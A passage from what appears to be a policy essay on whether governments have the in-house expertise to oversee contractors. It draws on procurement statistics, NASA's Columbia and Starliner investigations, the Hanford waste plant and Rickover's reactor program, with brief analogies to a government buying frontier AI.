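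Data on retirements support the same conclusion. When an additional 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of projects it awarded that year rose by 4.3 percent (standard error 1.8) and the work took almost 12 days longer (standard error 3.7). The cost of the median project rose by only 2.3 percent (standard error 1.5), which could be chance, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the increase in the average. Some of the effect may also come from having fewer engineers rather than from losing the most experienced ones.

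Liscow and colleagues roughly estimate that a project head one standard deviation better saves the state between $475,000 and $749,000 a year. The average project head costs $154,000 in salary and benefits, and senior engineers in the private sector earn $210,000 to $380,000. Even if the true saving were half as large, the state could afford to match private pay for its best project heads. The quality of project heads seemed to matter most where few eligible firms bid, as Kettl would have predicted, though the difference is only marginally significant.

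### Managers who buy research

*Buyers' role in innovation procurement* (Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2021) is the closest comparison to frontier AI. It covers 1,750 US research and development contracts from 2006 to 2012, most of them military. The study measures results by the number of patents that came out of each contract, because overruns are a poor guide to the quality of research. It again uses deaths among the buyer's staff to measure the buyer's competence, specifically the share of staff aged 45 or under and earning at least $50,000 who died in the six months before the award. Most of the staff in this group were probably managers.

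Decarolis and colleagues report that a 1 percent increase in that share leads to 32.3 percent fewer patents. Given the standard error, the true figure could be from about 7 to 50 percent. If "1 percent" means one percentage point, that increase is about five times the share of deaths at the 99th percentile, 0.21 percent. An office at that percentile would lose about 8 percent of its patents by the same estimate. Most contracts produced no patents, so they had to add a tiny number to every count before taking logarithms. Adding a different number changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

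The pattern of the results is more persuasive than the size of the effect. Deaths among all white-collar staff had no effect, so grief in the office is an unlikely explanation. Deaths of likely managers in the six months after the award did not reduce the number of patents, although the patents received fewer citations. The effect held in comparisons of the same contractor's work with different offices. It appeared in the Army and Air Force, whose project managers tend to have technical knowledge, but not in the Navy, whose contracting officers mostly lack it.

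That last comparison is the best statistical evidence that a buyer's technical knowledge improves research, but it is weakened by other differences between the services in what they buy and how they organize buying. Patents are also an imperfect measure of success, since a contractor can answer the government's question without producing anything to patent.

The studies of research contracts and California roads both suggest that a good buyer makes the most difference before signing. This is what one would expect if buyers can work out most of what they need in advance. With a frontier model, much of the important information arrives after training, so the work after signing may matter most, even though these studies find that a good buyer makes the least difference there.

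### Skill, teamwork and changes of plan

None of the studies tested whether officials understood the technology they were buying. The closest measure is a federal survey question about whether a unit can recruit people with the right skills. When Decarolis and colleagues compared the answers with ratings of each bureau's work, cooperation among colleagues mattered about ten times as much as skills. In the research contracts, offices with better cooperation produced more patents, while a combined score for skills and incentives made no clear difference. This supports Vann's point that knowledge is of little use if it stays in one office. But the weak result for skills deserves little weight, because an employee who thinks recruitment is going well may not know whether new colleagues could find a flaw in a contractor's reasoning.

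*What to Buy* (2013), a Virginia Tech study of 120 federal information technology investments and more than 200 of their contracts, found no statistically significant relationship between the program manager's formal qualification and the investment's ratings. The same was true of the type of contract, the amount of competition, the use of a team drawn from several offices, and payment for results. The findings held in two kinds of test and with four versions of the ratings. None of the more than 20 senior executives interviewed afterward disputed them, and nearly 70 percent were not surprised. A sample of this size could miss a modest effect, and a qualification is only a rough guide to what somebody knows. Still, the study does not support certifying existing program managers as a way to meet a government's need for AI expertise.

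Overruns and renegotiations can also be misleading measures of how well an official buys research. Suppose the official in the power-grid project notices a serious fault halfway through and has the company retrain the model. In the federal contract data, this would appear as a renegotiation, a delay and a cost overrun, and the official would look less competent than one who never noticed the fault. If the change went beyond the scope of the original contract, Decarolis and colleagues' main measures would leave it out. Distinguishing a wise change from a badly planned contract would require judging whether the change was worth making, which none of these studies does.

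## What accident investigations show at NASA

Accident investigators can often judge things that purchase records don't show, such as whether a late change of plan was wise, because they question the people who ran the project. After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven, a 13-member board investigated for nearly seven months. According to the executive summary reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the board had more than 120 staff and the support of some 400 NASA engineers. They examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

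The board asked whether NASA had handed too much of the Shuttle program to contractors. By then, 87 percent of NASA's $15 billion budget went to contracts, according to Government Executive's *Report spawns rethinking about NASA's reliance on contractors*.

### Engineers who could check the work

Cowing (2026), in *Amit Kshatriya*, reprints a letter to staff from Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator. It describes how a small team of engineers at the Langley Research Center designed the Mercury capsule, NASA's first crewed spacecraft, and built and tested the early mock-ups. When industry built the flight vehicles, Kshatriya writes, these engineers knew how to be a "demanding and capable customer" because they had done the work with their own hands. Bell made the same argument to Congress in 1962.

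During Apollo, NASA could check its contractors' work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) credits this ability to the agency's research and testing, hands-on engineering experience and exceptionally good staff. An engineer who has run such tests can judge whether a contractor's explanation of a failed test makes sense.

Apollo is weak evidence that in-house skill made the difference, because NASA also had far more money at the time. Its budget peaked at almost 4 percent of federal spending and has been around 1 percent or less since the early 1970s. The board also thought Apollo's success did lasting damage, because it left NASA's staff believing that they worked in a "perfect place" with unique knowledge of how to fly people safely, and managers became bad at accepting outside criticism.

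### The Shuttle operations contract

In the decade before the accident, the Shuttle program's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, wanted to move its engineers from routine Shuttle operations to the International Space Station and a future Mars mission. He also favored a management theory under which internal checks and balances are unnecessary and the people who do the work are responsible for its quality.

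In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that NASA could run with considerably less oversight. The committee wanted one company to take over operations, which NASA then managed through 86 contracts with 56 firms, and wanted NASA to cut back its safety and quality organization "without reducing safety". NASA's own safety advisory panel objected that the Shuttle might never be mature enough for a frozen design.

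José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that August. Two engineering teams at Kennedy, one from the contractor and one from the government, checked each other's work as they prepared each Shuttle for launch. Garcia admitted that this double-checking was expensive, but he considered it the main reason for the Shuttle's success and warned that NASA was about to abolish it to save money.

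NASA went ahead and awarded the contract without competition to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of the two largest Shuttle operations contractors, signing it on October 1, 1996. The company took over safety inspections and the integration of the Shuttle's parts, including many tasks NASA employees had done before. It had to meet a series of safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, and it kept 35 percent of any savings it achieved. NASA still owned the Shuttles, managed the overall safety process and decided whether to launch. Otherwise, NASA's engineers were to audit the company and gain "insight" into its work.

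NASA distinguishes insight from oversight. Engineers with insight watch the contractor's work, for example by reading test results and attending design reviews. Engineers with oversight check the work and must approve it before the contractor can continue. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, insight is a source of information and oversight is a right to decide. Under the 1996 contract, NASA kept the most important decision, whether to launch, but handed over much of the routine inspection through which its engineers had learned what condition a Shuttle was in.

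The Shuttle workforce shrank throughout this period:

| | 1993 | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,718 |
| Contractor employees | 26,310 | 21,029 | 15,744 |
| Contractor employees per civil servant | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

The number of civil servants fell by 55 percent and contractor employees by 40 percent, so each remaining civil servant had more contractor employees to oversee. More than half of the civil service cuts came before the operations contract took effect, which suggests that tight budgets mattered at least as much as outsourcing. Some of the early cuts may have been harmless, since the National Academy of Public Administration concluded in 1994 that NASA had achieved them mainly by working more efficiently.

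The later cuts are harder to defend. Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed them, especially those to safety staff. By early 2000, internal and outside studies had convinced NASA's leaders that the cuts had gone too far. The studies described "serious skill imbalances and an overtaxed core workforce" and a growing risk to safety. NASA announced that it would hire several hundred people for its human space flight centers. This is some of the best evidence in the board's report that NASA had lost capacity it needed, because NASA reached that conclusion three years before the accident, without hindsight.

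The savings were also smaller than promised. Supporters of the operations contract had expected $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate it saved a little over $1 billion in its first six years combined.

### What the Columbia board blamed

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the Shuttle reentered the atmosphere, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure from inside. Debris had struck Shuttles on dozens of earlier flights without doing serious damage, and NASA had become used to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam."

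The Columbia Accident Investigation Board connected the accident indirectly to outsourcing. NASA could not get a larger budget in the 1990s and would not give up any of its major programs, so its leaders tried to save money by cutting the Shuttle workforce and giving contractors some of the responsibility for safety oversight. The board traced the roots of the accident "in part" to the political conditions that led to these choices.

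In its executive summary, however, the board lists the organizational causes without naming the 1996 contract or the loss of civil servants. It blames compromises in the Shuttle's original design, years of tight resources, shifting priorities, schedule pressure, the lack of an agreed national purpose for human space flight, and the treatment of an experimental vehicle as a routine one. Part of the schedule pressure came from a deadline, which the board considered artificial, for delivering a section of the space station. The board also finds that people relied on past success where they should have run tests, that safety information did not reach those who needed it, and that an informal chain of command made decisions outside the rules.

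The foam also came from a part of the program that United Space Alliance did not run. NASA had meant to transfer the fuel tank contract to the company in a second phase, but the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the contract, blocked the transfer. The cross-checking that Garcia defended took place at Kennedy, where a second team might have caught a mistake in preparing the Shuttle. It would have made less difference to a fault that NASA already knew about and had accepted. Staffing could still have mattered, since Marshall lost 61 percent of its Shuttle civil servants between 1993 and 2002, but more engineers there would have helped only if managers were willing to treat the foam as a danger.

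The loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986 supports this reading, because it happened ten years before the operations contract. The commission that investigated it found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had repeatedly seen a joint behave unexpectedly but did not test it adequately, and that their managers came to accept the risk. It also found that NASA had made a contractor prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe. NASA can therefore make this kind of mistake without first outsourcing its inspections. In both accidents, the agency had relevant knowledge that did not reach, or did not persuade, the people making the decision. Vann found the same problem in much more ordinary purchases.

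An accident is also poor evidence that a system has become more dangerous. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates of the Shuttle's reliability ranging from 97 to 99 percent per flight. If reliability was in that range and stayed there, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in the 87 flights after Challenger was about 58 to 93 percent. NASA would probably have lost one even if it had kept every civil servant it had in 1993. To find out whether the cuts raised the risk, investigators would have to compare flights that had more government checking with flights that had less, including all those that landed safely. Accident boards do not make that comparison.

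Hindsight is a further difficulty, because an investigator who already knows what failed can pick out the relevant warnings from all the others. The chairman of the House committee, Sherwood Boehlert, said that the Columbia accident was "not even close" to a case where people could see the problems only afterward. Garcia's letter, the safety panel's objections and Bridges's threat to resign support him, since all are on record from before 2003. But although Garcia was right that NASA was giving up something valuable, Columbia was lost for a different reason from the one in the letter.

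### Starliner

After NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it depended on Russian spacecraft to reach the space station. Under its Commercial Crew Program, American companies would design and own new spacecraft and sell rides to NASA. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for $4.2 billion and with SpaceX for $2.6 billion.

Boeing's spacecraft, Starliner, had trouble on every test flight. On the first, in December 2019, a timing error made the uncrewed vehicle waste much of its propellant, and ten thrusters failed (NASASpaceflight, 2026). In 2021, 13 valves stuck shut before a planned launch, and when the vehicle flew again in May 2022, three more thrusters failed. NASA had responded to the 2019 flight with a plan to place its own staff alongside Boeing's software team and audit more of the software. The plan was a sensible response to the timing error, but thrusters kept failing.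 Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, later wrote that the investigations of the two uncrewed flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly.

Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024, for a mission of 8 to 14 days. As Starliner approached the space station, five of its thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The crew and ground controllers got four thrusters working again and docked. NASA then studied the flight data, ran tests at its own White Sands facility in New Mexico, and decided to bring Starliner home without the crew.

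Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that only one thruster was left to control the same movement, and that losing it would have meant losing a crew. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Although NASA had not fully understood Starliner beforehand, it had enough expertise and equipment in the summer of 2024 to judge the vehicle too risky.

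An independent team that NASA set up in February 2025 to investigate Boeing's Starliner interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, and finished its report in November. NASA released the report on February 19, 2026, with many technical details blacked out. The team identified three root causes, all in how NASA and Boeing managed the work rather than in a faulty part. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, the team found that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited its insight into Starliner's development. The team blamed Boeing for weak systems engineering (the work of making all the parts function together) and for relying on subcontractors without enough supervision. It also found that the Commercial Crew Program was so eager to have two successful suppliers that it accepted more risk.

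Boeing therefore had its own smart-buyer problem. Like the engine makers whose gearboxes failed, it was supposed to understand the whole machine but did not know enough about components it had bought.

Isaacman described NASA's part in stronger terms in a letter quoted in *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), a SpacePolicyOnline article. He wrote that a "limited-touch acquisition and management posture" had left NASA without the systems knowledge and insight to certify the spacecraft with confidence. Certification is NASA's formal judgment that a vehicle is fit to carry astronauts. He added that NASA was inconsistent about when it used insight or oversight, and that Boeing's design compromises went further than NASA fully understood.

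Isaacman had a reason to emphasize this finding, because he had ordered NASA to bring work back in-house less than two weeks earlier. But the investigators had listed the hands-off approach as a root cause in a report they finished before he took office.

NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The Challenger and Columbia disasters were Type A mishaps, but so is any accident that costs at least $2 million or in which a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Isaacman put the cost of this one at about $200 million. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight this way. Its inspector general blamed ambiguous reporting rules, while Isaacman wrote that concern for the program's reputation had influenced the initial decision not to declare a mishap.

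Ignorance explains only part of what went wrong. Tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA knew this and accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. During the mission, some staff felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Investigators had found the same reversal after Challenger. Aghion and Tirole's defense for an uninformed official is to demand proof before approval, but NASA did not hold to it under schedule pressure. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch.

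*NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 review by NASA's independent inspector general's office, concludes that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and was using components that had already flown. NASA accepted unrealistic launch schedules. The auditors also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing, after finding that NASA had authorized flights too early and that those flights might never happen.

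Investigators found that NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training but did not use it, so it never fully analyzed the failures that occurred there. This failure is more specific than a "hands-off approach", and a better contract would not have prevented it. NASA needed someone who knew the data were worth requesting and had time to study them.

### One buyer, two suppliers

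SpaceX had the same customer and the same kind of contract, but received $1.6 billion less. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule in 2020, and by June 2026 Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions. So a fixed-price contract and light oversight by the buyer do not by themselves produce a bad spacecraft, and much of the difference between the two results must come from the suppliers.

The buyer's knowledge still matters. An agency that hires an excellent supplier can look competent while knowing very little, but it needs knowledge to tell which supplier is excellent, and here NASA guessed wrong. It agreed to pay Boeing about 60 percent more than SpaceX and, according to the auditors, trusted Boeing because of its history. Kelman wanted agencies to weigh suppliers' past performance, but Boeing's strong record seems to have made NASA less careful with the company that needed more supervision.

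The comparison also covers only two companies, so it can't separate the effect of a supplier's quality from the effect of NASA's supervision. The auditors noted that SpaceX had technical problems of its own in the early years. If NASA staff who trusted Boeing spent more of their time on SpaceX, closer supervision may have contributed to SpaceX's success.

The fixed price protected NASA's budget. Boeing had to absorb most of the extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025, whereas under the cost-plus contracts of the 1960s the government would have paid them. But NASA still suffered six years of delays and spent $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights, and no contract could transfer the danger that the crew faced. The investigators listed poor engineering at Boeing among the root causes, but not deliberate cost-cutting, so Starliner is not a clear example of the problem in Hart and colleagues'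 model. NASA could also have insisted on more data under a fixed-price contract, though Boeing would probably have charged for it.

In 2024 NASA could refuse to put the crew back on Starliner because it had a second supplier, SpaceX, that could bring them home. But its wish to keep two suppliers made it more tolerant of Boeing's problems. When NASA announced the report, it acknowledged that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. A government that pays a second AI developer as a check on the first could also be tempted to tolerate problems, since judging either developer unfit would leave it without an alternative.

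### Hiring the engineers back

When Isaacman took over, NASA had just lost about 4,000 of its 17,500 employees. They had accepted the Trump administration's resignation and early retirement offers in 2025, leaving the agency with about 13,500. In 2000, NASA had stopped an earlier round of cuts before it got down to 17,500 because its leaders thought the cuts had already gone too far.

On February 6, 2026, Isaacman ordered NASA to restore its "core competencies". SpacePolicyOnline printed the directive in *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026). In it, Isaacman argues that dependence on contractors had eroded NASA's abilities, increased risk and added more than $1 billion a year in overhead. Center directors and other senior managers had 30 days to identify expertise that NASA had outsourced or lacked, and to propose which jobs and work to bring back. Other offices then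 had to plan how to do this, including what it would cost and which contracts NASA would have to renegotiate or end.

Isaacman's directive also told procurement staff to secure, in future contracts and in existing ones where applicable, a right to the specifications, software, tools and documents that NASA needs to build, repair and operate equipment itself. That could give engineers much better insight, but NASA does not always use the rights it has, as the simulator data showed.

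*A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, a May letter to staff, explains which contractors qualify for conversion (Isaacman, 2026). NASA had more than 40,000 contractors, and the best candidates were those in launch, operations and critical engineering who had worked only for NASA for years and expected to stay. Isaacman reported that the early pilots alone would save more than $100 million a year. In the same reorganization, the associate administrator also became chief engineer, and the offices that run missions began reporting directly to Isaacman. This was meant to keep technical advice separate from responsibility for the programs, in line with the Columbia board's recommendation.

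NASA converted the first contractors at the Stennis Space Center to civil servants in July. *Contractor to Civil Servant* (NASA, 2026) profiles Ray Williams, who had worked at a rocket test complex there as a contractor since 1998 and now supervises test support as a civil servant. In August, Kshatriya swore in 180 more civil servants at the Ames Research Center and said they had already contributed to NASA's missions for years, perhaps decades.

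That group is less than 5 percent of the number who left in 2025, although other centers converted people too. Converting contractors adds little new knowledge, because the same people mostly keep doing similar work. But NASA now employs them directly, so it can assign Williams to another test, or to check a supplier's results, without negotiating with an employer that has its own interests. NASA still lacks the experience of those who left, and it also has to recruit from outside, partly through a program of temporary appointments for engineers.

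Isaacman described some practical results in a September note, reprinted in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026). NASA teams and senior leaders were visiting suppliers to get late valves and actuators back on schedule, and NASA was building some components itself when necessary. A capable buyer does this when a supplier falls behind, though Isaacman was reporting on his own program.

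That month, however, some employees told NPR that abrupt relocations had deprived them of equipment and colleagues they needed to make sophisticated spacecraft (Eisner, *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*, 2026). NASA was moving engineers out of laboratories to reduce waste, according to Delaware Public Media's *NASA moves engineers out of labs, raising concerns about spacecraft production* (2026). If the employees are right, NASA was weakening its ability to build things in some places while trying to restore it in others. The inspector general had also warned in June that a staff shortage might further hinder oversight of the crew program.

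On November 18, nine months after the original directive, NASA launched NASA Builds, an agencywide effort to carry out Isaacman's plan to rebuild its technical strength. By then NASA had converted some contractors to civil servants and begun to intervene more with suppliers, but it had not yet had time to show that it could judge suppliers' work better. It will have to judge Starliner, which the inspector general does not expect to be certified before 2027.

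## What audits and program histories show at the Energy and Defense departments

Auditors return to the same projects for decades, so they can follow a buyer's behavior as problems slowly develop, whereas an accident board examines a project once, after it has failed. Auditors have had many such problems to track at the Energy Department.

### Thirty-six years on the high-risk list

In 1990 GAO began listing the federal activities most vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. The first list included the Energy Department's management of its contractors because the department had a record of managing and overseeing them inadequately, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). The entry has stayed on the list, although in 2009 GAO narrowed it to the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons and the office that cleans up old weapons sites.

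The Energy Department inherited this dependence from the Second World War, when the government hired companies and universities to run the secret plants and laboratories that built the atomic bomb. The government kept the arrangement afterward. Kettl's extreme case of the smart-buyer problem was therefore a government that owned the factories but relied on the companies running them to know what was going on inside. In 1989, federal agents looking for evidence of environmental crimes searched Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The department had been paying Rockwell performance bonuses in the years before the search.

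Cleaning up after such plants is now one of the department's largest jobs. According to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), the cleanup office spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion annual budget on contracts, and its contractors employ more than 25,000 people.

Thirty-six years on the list strongly indicates that the trouble persists, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of expertise is the cause. Much of the cleanup is unprecedented, and even an expert buyer would have underestimated some of it. The waste plant at Hanford, in Washington State, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of lacking expertise from those of doing unprecedented work.

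### The Hanford waste plant

Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons until the late 1980s and left about 54 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste in 177 aging underground tanks. In December 2000 the Energy Department hired Bechtel to design and build a plant that would turn much of this waste into glass. The contract reimbursed Bechtel's costs and added a fee that depended on meeting cost targets. The department expected to pay $4.3 billion and to have the plant finished in 2011.

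GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2007) put the estimate at $12.2 billion. It rose to nearly $17 billion by 2018 and $18.5 billion in August 2025. The latest figure covers the facility for the less radioactive waste, but only the design of the facility for the most radioactive waste. Officials think building and starting up the second facility could cost up to $14 billion more. An additional $14 billion would bring the total to more than seven times the original estimate.

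Some of this growth has nothing to do with oversight. The original estimate was probably too low, because the previous contractor, BNFL, had proposed $15.2 billion in 2000, though that price included private financing and is not directly comparable. The department fired BNFL soon after the proposal, according to HeraldNet. The department also enlarged the plant after signing the contract, raising the capacity of the section that separates the waste by 40 percent and quadrupling the planned output of glass from the most radioactive part of the waste.

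The department's mistake about earthquakes is a clearer failure of technical review, because it took another agency's engineers to catch an error in the department's own analysis. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2006), an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, told a House subcommittee how it checked the safety of the plant's design. Its staff had questioned whether the department's earthquake study was adequate, and a new study found that the department had underestimated what a severe earthquake would do to the plant. Construction was already under way when engineers had to raise the seismic criteria in their calculations by 38 percent. Partly because of this, the department slowed the work, and the construction workforce on site fell from about 1,800 to about 400.

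Building before the design was finished made every such discovery more expensive. LMI's *Hanford Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant Project* (2006), a review by a consulting organization, reports that engineering design was only about 30 percent complete in April 2003, when the department revised the contract. In 2012 GAO reported that the plant was more than 55 percent built with 80 percent of the design done, while guidelines for civilian nuclear plants called for at least 90 percent of the design to be finished before construction began. GAO also found that the department had in some cases rewarded Bechtel too early for resolving technical problems, which may well happen when officials cannot tell whether a solution works.

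GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2006), testimony to Congress, attributes the plant's higher costs, delays and safety concerns to management problems at both Bechtel and the Energy Department. GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2018) adds that the plant's quality assurance program did not always catch engineering errors and construction defects, and that some problems recurred.

The department did have some knowledge of its own, though. In a 2012 internal memo, its engineering director at the plant argued that Bechtel should lose its authority over the design, HeraldNet reported in *Federal memo criticizes nuclear cleanup contractor*. Bechtel is still the plant's contractor. Hiring another engineer like the director would have helped little unless someone with the power to act was willing to listen.

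In fiscal years 2005 and 2006, Bechtel charged the Energy Department $40 million to $60 million a month on invoices that gave little detail, and federal staff did little or no review of them. They relied on another agency's approval of Bechtel's company-wide financial systems and on Bechtel to check its subcontractors. The department replied that its controls met the rules and adequately prevented improper payments, but GAO disagreed. A later audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the contract gave officials only 7 days to review an invoice, instead of the typical 30, and that they did not use all 7. Bechtel had billed for fees that the contract did not allow, and the department found out when Bechtel disclosed the error.

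The plant finally began treating the less radioactive waste in October 2025. The department plans to finish 90 percent of the second facility's design before starting construction, which suggests it has learned from the first, although it has already begun installing a few components. The department still has not settled what to buy. Experts GAO consulted in 2024 thought cheaper methods could treat some of the waste meant for this facility. None of their alternatives would need the separate pretreatment building, which would cost another $9 billion to complete. GAO recommended pausing construction while the department reassessed what was in the tanks, but the department refused.

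### Contractors that check themselves

The people who ran the department's laboratories had the opposite complaint. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, concluded that Congress and the department were burdening the laboratories with too many rules, inspections and detailed instructions. A congressionally mandated commission reached a similar conclusion in 2015. It wanted the department to say what it needed and let the laboratories decide how to provide it.

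This complaint is compatible with Kettl's, because an agency can send many inspectors to a laboratory without sending anyone who can judge its science. The Bell Report noted in 1962 that officials without technical criteria tend to check procedures. But the directors who testified to these panels had an interest in less supervision, and good work at a research laboratory is no evidence that a company handling plutonium needs less supervision.

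One way to reduce inspections is to have contractors inspect themselves. The department requires many of them to run a contractor assurance system, a set of procedures for assessing their own work, recording problems, ranking them by severity, fixing them and reporting to the government. Federal officials are supposed to judge how well the system works and use that judgment to decide how closely to watch the contractor. If the system is reliable, a small federal staff can concentrate on the worst dangers.

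In August 2026 GAO reported on how the cleanup office judged these systems under three contracts, at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos. Federal officials at Hanford and Idaho had rated their contractors' systems effective, but neither they nor headquarters had defined "effective" or set criteria for it, and GAO could not determine how they had reached their ratings. Los Alamos officials listed several concerns and gave no rating.

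Contractors' own reviews gave reason to doubt their records of problems. At Hanford, a contractor responsible for a different part of the site than Bechtel reviewed 33 of its most serious problems and found that it had closed 13 improperly and without enough documentation. At Los Alamos, an independent review commissioned by the contractor found that employees were reluctant to enter problems in the tracking system and that managers pressed them to rank problems as minor. That same year, federal officials counted the contractor's improved participation in the system as a strength when they set its fee.

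Idaho shows why the missing definition matters. Over eight months, workers there had 15 incidents that put them at risk of too much radiation, mostly during routine work. The contractor's system identified the pattern, but only after the fifteenth incident, so it could be judged either a success or a failure. Headquarters officials could not have settled the question, because they did not know about the incidents until GAO's auditors asked.

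A 2024 assessment by the department's independent oversight office is better evidence of how common the problem is than three contracts, because it used a representative sample of about 4,000 safety issues at nine sites. Contractors had handled 25 percent of them inadequately. Four contractors had classified hundreds of violations and deficiencies as optional improvements or suggestions, and then acted on them late or not at all.

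An official can learn little from the number of reported problems alone, because a careful contractor may report more than a careless one. To interpret the number, the official needs an independent sample, taken by people who can recognize when the contractor has called a serious problem minor. A government that relied on an AI developer's own safety tests would need the same kind of check.

The cleanup office has been slow to build this check. The safety board told the department in 2022 that it lacked consistent criteria for judging contractors' systems, and the department agreed to develop them. In January 2026, headquarters officials knew of no concrete steps to do so. They also had not carried out a planned schedule for assessing their field offices since 2020. The department accepted all four of GAO's August recommendations, including one to define effectiveness.

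### Fewer people to do the checking

Officials told GAO that they expected to rely more on contractors' assurance systems because they were short of staff. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a separate report from May, documents the shortage. The cleanup office had 1,272 federal employees at the end of fiscal year 2023 and 856 two years later, a fall of 33 percent. In fiscal 2025, 409 people left, 312 of them through the Trump administration's deferred resignation program. Fourteen nuclear engineers left that year, and only 19 remained.

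The office was short of people before 2025. GAO counted 263 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2023 and reported in 2024 that understaffing had contributed to delays, overruns and workplace accidents. By the end of fiscal 2025, 45 percent of the positions the office had said it needed were vacant. It planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026, fewer than half the number who had just left. It was also reconsidering how many positions it needed, and a lower target would reduce the vacancy rate even if the office hired no one.

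The federal staff at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in a year, according to The Spokesman-Review. About 13,000 people work at the site, roughly 60 for every federal employee.

Staff losses also affect what the government asks for. Since 2019 the cleanup office has signed contracts lasting up to 15 years with one company per contract, and worked out the individual jobs afterward. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (July 2026) examines the 57 jobs, worth nearly $20 billion, that the office had ordered this way by March 2025. Because contractors know the sites well, the office wanted them to help define the results they would deliver. At one site, the contractor marked up the first draft of the ten-year plan for its own work. Officials there said that since the resignations they had depended more on the contractor for staff and for knowledge of the site's history.

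By the time the two sides negotiate a job, the government has no other bidder. Officials said they could in theory bring in another company, but GAO found no case in which they had done so after cleanup started, and officials at several sites said switching would cost too much. At Hanford, the contractor met 22 of the 26 goals in one order, but the office had changed the work required for 12 of those 22. Some of the changes may have been sensible, but that is hard to tell from the files, which is a problem for an official who has to decide whether the contractor earned its fee.

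Contract terms can help when an agency lacks expertise. In the orders GAO reviewed, costs generally grew least under contract types that put more of the risk on the contractor. But companies accept a fixed price more readily when they know how to do the work, so easier jobs may explain part of the difference.

### Rickover's engineers

The contrast is sharper at the Defense Department, where some offices set out to acquire technical knowledge and others deliberately gave it up. The best-known example of the first kind is Naval Reactors, which develops nuclear propulsion for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers.

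Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, went to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee in 1946 with a few other officers to study nuclear technology, years before the Navy had a reactor to buy. From 1949 he ran the Navy's reactor program from posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He interviewed the engineers he hired, and his office trained them. Westinghouse and General Electric ran the laboratories that designed the reactors, but they needed approval from Rickover's engineers for important technical decisions. His representatives at the laboratories and shipyards reported directly to him, so he did not have to wait for contractors to tell him about problems.

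The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy has never reported a reactor accident on one of its ships. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Its reactor shut down, which probably helped keep it from surfacing, but investigators thought the trouble had started with a leak in a seawater pipe.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Rickover had both a high E and the right to decide, the combination in which expertise helps most. He also stayed until 1982, long enough to live with the consequences of his early decisions, while a military program manager often moves on after a few years. His successors serve eight-year terms.

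Rickover's critics complained that he was slow to accept ideas from outside his office and steered the Navy toward large, expensive submarines. The Defense Science Board warned of this danger in 1962. Rickover worked on a single family of technology for one customer with steady funding. An office that had to buy satellites one year and software the next would struggle to build the same depth of expertise.

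### An adviser that could not sell missiles

The Air Force had no such team in 1954, when it made long-range nuclear missiles an urgent priority. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the program, doubted that his own officers had enough scientific knowledge to manage it. Convair, the aircraft company developing the Atlas missile, wanted to manage the whole project, but Schriever and his advisers doubted that the company had enough scientific knowledge either.

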